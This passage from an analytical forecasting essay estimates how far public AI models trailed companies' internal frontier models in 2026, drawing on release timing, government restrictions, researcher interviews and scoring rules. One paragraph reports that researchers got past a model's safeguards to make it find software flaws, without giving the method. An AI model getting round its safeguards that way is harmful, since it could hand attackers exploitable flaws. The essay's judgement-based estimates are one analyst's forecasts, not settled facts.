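| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

These results assume one flaw. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, so the length depends heavily on the number of flaws, which the researchers chose mainly to keep the calculation manageable.

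It also depends on how much the developer is assumed to lose by delaying. In the game, defenders lose 1 unit for each week of attacks on an entirely unpatched flaw, and the developer loses 0.05 units for each week of delay. With a 24-week head start, the developer therefore loses 1.2 units and defenders avoid losing 3.48. If the developer lost 0.15 units a week, its loss would exceed the defenders' benefit, though a shorter head start might still be worthwhile. The developer in the game also treats defenders' losses as its own. A company that gave them a tenth of that weight would value the benefit of the 24-week head start at only 0.35 units and would release much sooner.

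The game has no rival developers. This matters most for the release lag, because one developer can give defenders exclusive access only until another releases a model with the same skills. A 24-week head start from 7 April would have ended on 22 September, and by then the open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar hacking skills.

Defenders used the time they had. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws using Mythos Preview, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

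### Limits set by the US government

In June 2026, the US government restricted two frontier models within two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June for a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before wider release. The scheme was not yet in place when the restrictions began.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

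The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic, which had a large stake in the dispute, reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

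The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the limits after government testing, and Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the public release for 9 July.

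The restrictions lasted only 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6. Dean Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that users had never before had to go back to less capable models. But the best public score fell by only 0.8 points, because customers could still buy GPT-5.5 Pro.

A longer restriction on several companies would matter more, because it would also weaken the pressure to release. In the earlier example, three equally good developers each have 27 percent of the market and an open-weight alternative has 19 percent. If one developer releases nothing for three months while everyone else keeps up with the frontier, its share falls to 15 percent under the release game's formula. If all three stop and only the open-weight alternative improves, each developer's share falls to 22 percent, a loss of 5 percentage points instead of 12.

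Pre-release testing may add less than its full length to the preparation delay. If the government tests a model while the developer is still finishing its own safety work, a 30-day testing period could add a few days or nothing.

### What AI researchers expect

Before any of this happened, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers about models that can contribute meaningfully to building better ones. Twenty of them gave a clear view on whether companies would release such models. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave answers in between, for instance that it would depend on the company. (The 17 of 25 in the study's abstract is a broader count, of those who expected companies or governments to reserve such models increasingly for themselves.)

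| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A public model would help rivals | Keeping it internal | 12 |
| Computing is scarce | Keeping it internal | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Keeping it internal | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Governments may prevent companies from keeping it to themselves | Release | 7 |
| Some companies' business or culture favours openness | Release | 6 |
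| Customers know valuable uses that the developer doesn't | Release | 4 |
| The knowledge will spread anyway | Release | 3 |

The reasons reported in the study are more useful than its percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, a result of ten out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 30 to 70 percent of researchers. The percentages also depend on how Claude, an AI model, sorted the transcripts into the three groups.

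The larger group of interviewees, who expected secrecy, has been partly wrong so far. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, and it sells several of them. The group may still prove right about stronger models.

### Scarce computing

A developer can't use the same chips for research while they are serving customers. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. By comparison, at the 44 percent gross margin that PitchBook estimates for Anthropic, $100,000 spent serving customers brings in about $180,000.

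If research were really that much more valuable, a company would move chips to it until the next chip was worth about as much in either use, and would still serve customers with the rest. A shortage of chips limits how much a developer sells, but it is a weak reason to sell only old models unless the new one needs far more computing per answer.

Anthropic responded to the shortage by rationing access to Fable 5. It expected high demand, so it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and charge for use after that. It also set Fable 5's price at less than half that of Mythos Preview. A model as expensive as Mythos Preview might have been hard to offer widely even without the security risk.

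### Copying through a model's outputs

Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts by outsiders to distil Claude. One interviewee expected companies to respond by keeping their largest models internal and selling smaller ones distilled from them. If scaling01 is right that Fable 5 imitates Mythos Preview, Anthropic has already done this. The public lost little, since Anthropic says users will mostly find Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better.

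Safeguards are another partial defense against copying. When Fable 5's classifiers suspect an attempt at copying, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Withholding a model also does not protect against a rival that reaches the same capability without copying, as OpenAI nearly did with GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Using the model for research

A company has a reason to withhold a model that is useful for research if serving customers would take chips away from that research, or if rivals would use the model to speed up their own work. Otherwise, it can sell the model and use it for research at the same time.

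The release game's formula gives a rough estimate of the second effect. Suppose a developer is 3.5 months ahead of two equal rivals. If it releases its model, the rivals use it too and the lead stays the same. If it keeps the model private for six months, only its own research speeds up, and it still sells models as good as its rivals'. Withholding then costs about 5.7 percent of annual market revenue. The last column shows how long the developer would need to recover that amount from the longer lead.

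| Research speed-up from private use | Lead after six months | Time to recover the lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 6.5 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |

The lead would have to last that long, but in the sales data, developers that pulled ahead lost about a third of their advantage within six months. A 20 percent speed-up is therefore a poor reason to wait, while a doubling is a strong one. The relevant speed-up is the one over rivals that are using their own best models. METR found that Anthropic's scores have been rising almost twice as fast as before, but this does not show that private use gives Anthropic an edge of that size over OpenAI.

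Anthropic does not seem to have withheld Mythos Preview to gain a research advantage. In its survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic also concluded that the model's unusually large gains had not come from AI speeding up its research. The company's own survey is weak evidence, but it also offered the model to outside organisations within six weeks, which it had little reason to do if it wanted a private research advantage.

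### A company that is sure of its lead

A large lead makes waiting less risky, which fits Buck and Anders's view that a clear leader would feel less pressure to release. A developer that is six months ahead can wait three months and still launch the best model on the market, while one that is only a month ahead would launch a model that is already behind. The developer that is further ahead loses more sales while it waits, but it can take the lead whenever it chooses. If its models speed up its research, its lead grows in the meantime.

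A developer can't easily tell how large its lead is. OpenAI closed most of Mythos Preview's lead within two months, and Anthropic could not have known in February what OpenAI would release in April. Companies can also underestimate a lead. Buck had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew how to train models to reason at length.

Leaks also shorten a developer's lead. Buck reports that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him what seem to be important commercial secrets, and that some companies are good at following rumours about their competitors.

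The need for money puts less pressure on a developer to release its best model than one interviewee, a startup founder, suggested. The founder argued that holding a model back is expensive because AI companies must raise billions of dollars every year. But investors want growing revenue, which does not have to come from the company's best model. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 while it withheld Mythos Preview. A leading company has to offer customers something about as good as its rivals' public models, and it can keep anything better private. Competition therefore limits the release lag more when the second-best company's public models are stronger. If that company also holds models back, because of a government limit or because its own staff doubt that its newest models are safe to release, the leader can wait longer.

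### A compulsory wait before research use

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days that would directly restrict the private use of new models. During the wait, a company could sell a much stronger model but could not use it to gain a research advantage. That would remove one reason to keep the model internal, and applying the rule to every frontier developer would reduce the fear of falling behind.

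Under the rule, a developer's researchers could still use a model before the public got it. If the wait had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, Anthropic could have started using it for research between 25 April and 25 May, two to six weeks before Fable 5 came out.

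## Combining the evidence into an estimate

An outsider can estimate the release lag in six steps:

1. Fix the date, the companies and the kind of access.
2. Estimate the preparation delay.
3. Add the time since the last release.
4. Work out a separate lag for the case in which a company deliberately withholds its best model, and give that case a probability.
5. Convert the months to capability points.
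6. State a range.

Several steps depend on judgement because companies have published few dates. Anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### Date, companies and access

We estimate how far public models lag the best internal ones in general ability on 3 December 2026. We assume that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google holds the research frontier, which is a judgement. A restricted model counts as unreleased.

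*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes internally deployed models from unreleased ones. Internally deployed models do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, and may also be available to the public. Unreleased models are available only to their developer. A company's statement about its internally deployed models may therefore describe one that is already on sale and omit an unreleased one that staff hardly use.

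### If companies release as usual

The few dated cases are consistent with a preparation delay of anywhere from three weeks to almost five months. Two months is a reasonable judgement. If a model gains 1 point during those two months while the frontier gains 2 points a month, the model's gain offsets half a month of frontier progress, so the effective delay is 1.5 months.

The leading developers release models about six times a year, often within days of one another. The best public model has therefore been available for zero to two months, or one month on average. Adding the preparation delay gives a lag of 2.5 months.

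### If a company withholds its best model

The public then has to wait until a rival releases something as good. Since September 2024, rivals have taken a median of 3.4 months to match a new public record. That period starts when the record holder releases its model, so we add the 1.5 months of preparation before that release. Adding another month for the average time since the rival's release gives 5.9 months. This estimate is slightly too high, because the rival's model usually beats the old record instead of just equalling it.

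METR's spring inspection points to a shorter lag. Although Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public at the time, METR's reported finding implies that the public was less than four months behind when Fable 5 came out. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's report, all four companies confirmed that the models they shared were their best. The estimate of five months is a judgement between the two figures.

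A company with a much larger lead could keep the public waiting far longer. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, while no model since has led for much more than three months. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4 secret, the public might have waited 19 months from the end of its pretraining for a model as good.

### How likely is withholding?

A company is withholding a model if it has finished preparing one better than any public model and is keeping it from the public, by choice or under a government order. The known cases in 2026 are Mythos Preview, from 7 April to 9 June, and Fable 5, which was suspended from 12 June to 1 July. Together they cover 82 of the 336 days from 1 January to 3 December, or 24 percent. Because the two models are closely related, those days are closer to one observation than to 82 independent ones. Companies may also have withheld models that nobody outside knows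 about.

The count leaves out Anthropic's Model 2, which the company said it never intended to release. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be highly specialised for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release. Including the 48 days between Anthropic's report and the release of Fable 5.1 raises the share to 39 percent.

Mills's report that many employees think their strongest models are too unsafe to release should further raise the probability that a company is withholding a model. Suppose we judge that insiders would be 60 percent likely to give such an account if a company were withholding a model, and 20 percent likely if none were. The report then triples the odds, from 82:254 to 246:254, which raises the probability from 24 to 49 percent, or about 50.

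### The estimate for early December 2026

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation delay, less improvement during it | 1.5 months | Judgement from a few dated models |
| Time since the last release | 1 month | Average at six releases a year |
| Lag if companies release as usual | 2.5 months | Sum of the two rows above |
| Lag if a company withholds its best model | 5 months | Judgement |
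| Uncertainty in each lag | A factor of 1.8 either way | Judgement |
| Probability of withholding | 50% | Judgement |
| Speed of the frontier | 20 points a year | Judgement between two measured trends |

The factor of 1.8 gives an 80 percent range of 1.4 to 4.5 months if companies release as usual, and 2.8 to 9 months if one withholds its best model. To combine the cases, let *p* be the probability of withholding. The chance that the lag is at most *t* months is

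(1 − *p*)*F*₁(*t*) + *pF*₂(*t*),

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the chances in the usual case and the withholding case. The results below assume that each lag follows a lognormal distribution, in which being too high by some factor is as likely as being too low by the same factor.

| Probability of withholding | Median lag (months) | 80% range (months) | Chance that the lag exceeds six months |
|---|---|---|---|
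| 10% | 2.6 | 1.4–5.1 | 6% |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.5–6.2 | 11% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.7–7.5 | 19% |
| 75% | 4.3 | 2.0–8.3 | 27% |
| 90% | 4.7 | 2.4–8.8 | 31% |

The best public model in early December 2026 was therefore probably about three and a half months behind the research frontier, with an 80 percent range of 1.7 to 7.5 months. Raising the probability of withholding from 25 to 75 percent adds 1.4 months to the median.

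The length of the lag in the withholding case matters about as much. If it were eight months instead of five, the median would rise from 3.5 to 4.5 months and the top of the range to almost twelve.

### From months to points

Epoch AI's trend for the best public models is 14 points a year, while scaling01 fitted 25 points a year to Anthropic's models. At 20 points a year, a lag of 3.5 months is a gap of about 6 points. Allowing for uncertainty in both the lag and the rate of progress, the 80 percent range for the gap is roughly 3 to 13 points.

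When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of tasks that models can complete, as METR measures it. If this still holds, a gap of 6 points means that the best internal model can handle tasks about 2.3 times as long as the best public one can.

The internal model's actual score is harder to estimate. On Epoch AI's trend, a record-setting public model released on 3 December would score 168.8, with a 90 percent range of 165.2 to 175.0. That range is wider than the estimated gap, so a forecaster should start from the best public model's measured score instead of the trend. Even measured scores may become less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

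### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability:

- 3 months at 2 points a month is 6 points.
- 3 months at 4 points a month is 12 points.

If task length doubles every 5 points, the first gap corresponds to tasks 2.3 times as long and the second to tasks 5.3 times as long. Release dates alone would not show this change.

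When progress speeds up, the gap takes time to grow. If the pace doubled six weeks ago, a three-month lag covers six weeks at the old pace and six at the new one, so the gap is 9 points. It reaches 12 after another six weeks.

In Mowshowitz's summary of METR's autumn findings, the plausible range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. A three-month lag that used to equal 6 points would then equal 8 to 18.

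An out-of-date speed also distorts conversions from points to months. If the frontier now gains 4 points a month, a 12-point gap is a lag of three months, but a forecaster who still assumed 2 points a month would estimate six months.

### What other estimates measure

Buck imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball showing everything an outsider would know *n* months later, and asked which *n* would make the two equally useful for helping AI go well. Buck and Anders estimate 2.5 months. This equals the lag in the usual case only by coincidence, because their estimate covers safety methods, company culture and training techniques as well as models. They think staff learn about new capabilities only slightly before outsiders do.

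The estimate also depends on how much the person asking already knows. Buck often talks to people at AI companies, so he would learn less from working at one than someone without those contacts would. An employee may also know little about rival companies or even other teams. The figure could therefore stay at 2.5 months even if the release lag changed a lot.

A six-month lead for internal models over public ones is plausible if a company is withholding its best model, but too high as a general rule. Some commentators assume a lead of about this size, usually without specifying whether they are comparing models from one company or the whole industry, or whether they mean general ability or a few impressive skills. One objection is that OpenAI's staff would have little use for Anthropic's public coding tool, Claude Code, if they had models from six months in the future, though the best internal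 model may be too slow, expensive or unpolished for everyday coding.

In June 2026, one commentator said the gap between public and internal models was wider than ever, and Andrew Trask, founder of the nonprofit OpenMined, disagreed. Published evidence mostly supports Trask. GPT-4 was released after a seven-month wait, longer than any documented in 2026. The gap was 4.4 points on the index when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and Anthropic's Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 in July 2026. However, those two figures come from different versions of the index, and another company could have had a larger lead. The commentator could also have been right about a narrower skill, such as AI research.

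### Common errors

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) repeats Mills's report and adds no new witnesses. If a forecaster treated it as independent and tripled the odds again, the probability of withholding would rise from 49 to 74 percent, and the median lag from 3.5 months to about 4.3. Similarly, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) appears to describe the same interviews as Field and colleagues' study, under a slightly different title. A forecaster can avoid this error by tracing each claim back to the people who saw the model and counting claims that lead to the same people only once.

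Evidence can also be counted twice within the calculation. METR's inspection is already a reason to use five months instead of 5.9 for the withholding case, so it should not also lower the probability of withholding.

Another error is to mistake a demonstration of one ability for a general lead. The sign of this error is that an estimate for all abilities rises after news about only one. In its data from May 2026, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no general score, which requires results on at least four benchmarks. Success in mathematics is a good reason to raise an estimate for mathematics, but a weaker reason to raise the estimate for general ability.

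Forecasters may also take a company's silence to mean that it has no hidden model. An estimate that falls because a company has announced nothing probably contains this error. Suppose a company with a hidden model would say nothing 95 percent of the time, and a company without one would always say nothing. Silence should then lower a 50 percent probability of a hidden model only to 49 percent. Details missing from an inspection report are equally weak evidence when the company could remove them, as Anthropic could in METR's autumn assessment.

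### Scoring the estimate later

A forecaster should record the date, the definitions, the range and the probability of withholding before new evidence arrives. Later disclosures can then set upper and lower bounds on the true lag.

The date a public model first worked gives a minimum for the lag. If the best public model on 3 December first worked on 1 October, the research frontier had reached that level by 1 October, so the lag was at least two months. An inspection can give a maximum. If inspectors had found on 1 September that no company had anything better than that model, the lag on 3 December would be at most about three months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists exercises for February to March and August to October 2026, but the second covered only Anthropic, so it cannot give a maximum for the whole industry.

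A later release can also show how large the gap was at an earlier date, as o3's did. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027 that scores 8 points above the best public model of December 2026, and discloses that the new model was already working in November. If the model gained 2 of those points while being prepared for release, the gap in December was at least 6 points.

Both scores must come from the same version of the index. GPT-5.5 Pro led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.7 points in Epoch AI's May 2026 data, but by 7.1 points in its September data. Combining an old score with a new one could create or erase a gap as large as the one being measured.

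A scoring rule for ranges should reward accuracy without encouraging false confidence. One standard rule scores an 80 percent range by adding its width to ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, with lower scores being better. If the true lag is five months, the range of 1.7 to 7.5 months scores 5.8, while a range of 3 to 4 months scores 11, because its width is 1 and it misses by a month. If the true lag is 3.5 months, the narrower range scores 1 and the wider one still scores 5.8.

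The probability of withholding needs its own score. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the company was withholding a model and 0 if not. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, while one of 90 percent scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

The first results will come from models that companies release quickly, so early scoring will make estimates of a short lag look more accurate than they are. Setting a scoring deadline in advance, such as the end of 2027, and reporting which questions remain unanswered would make this bias visible.
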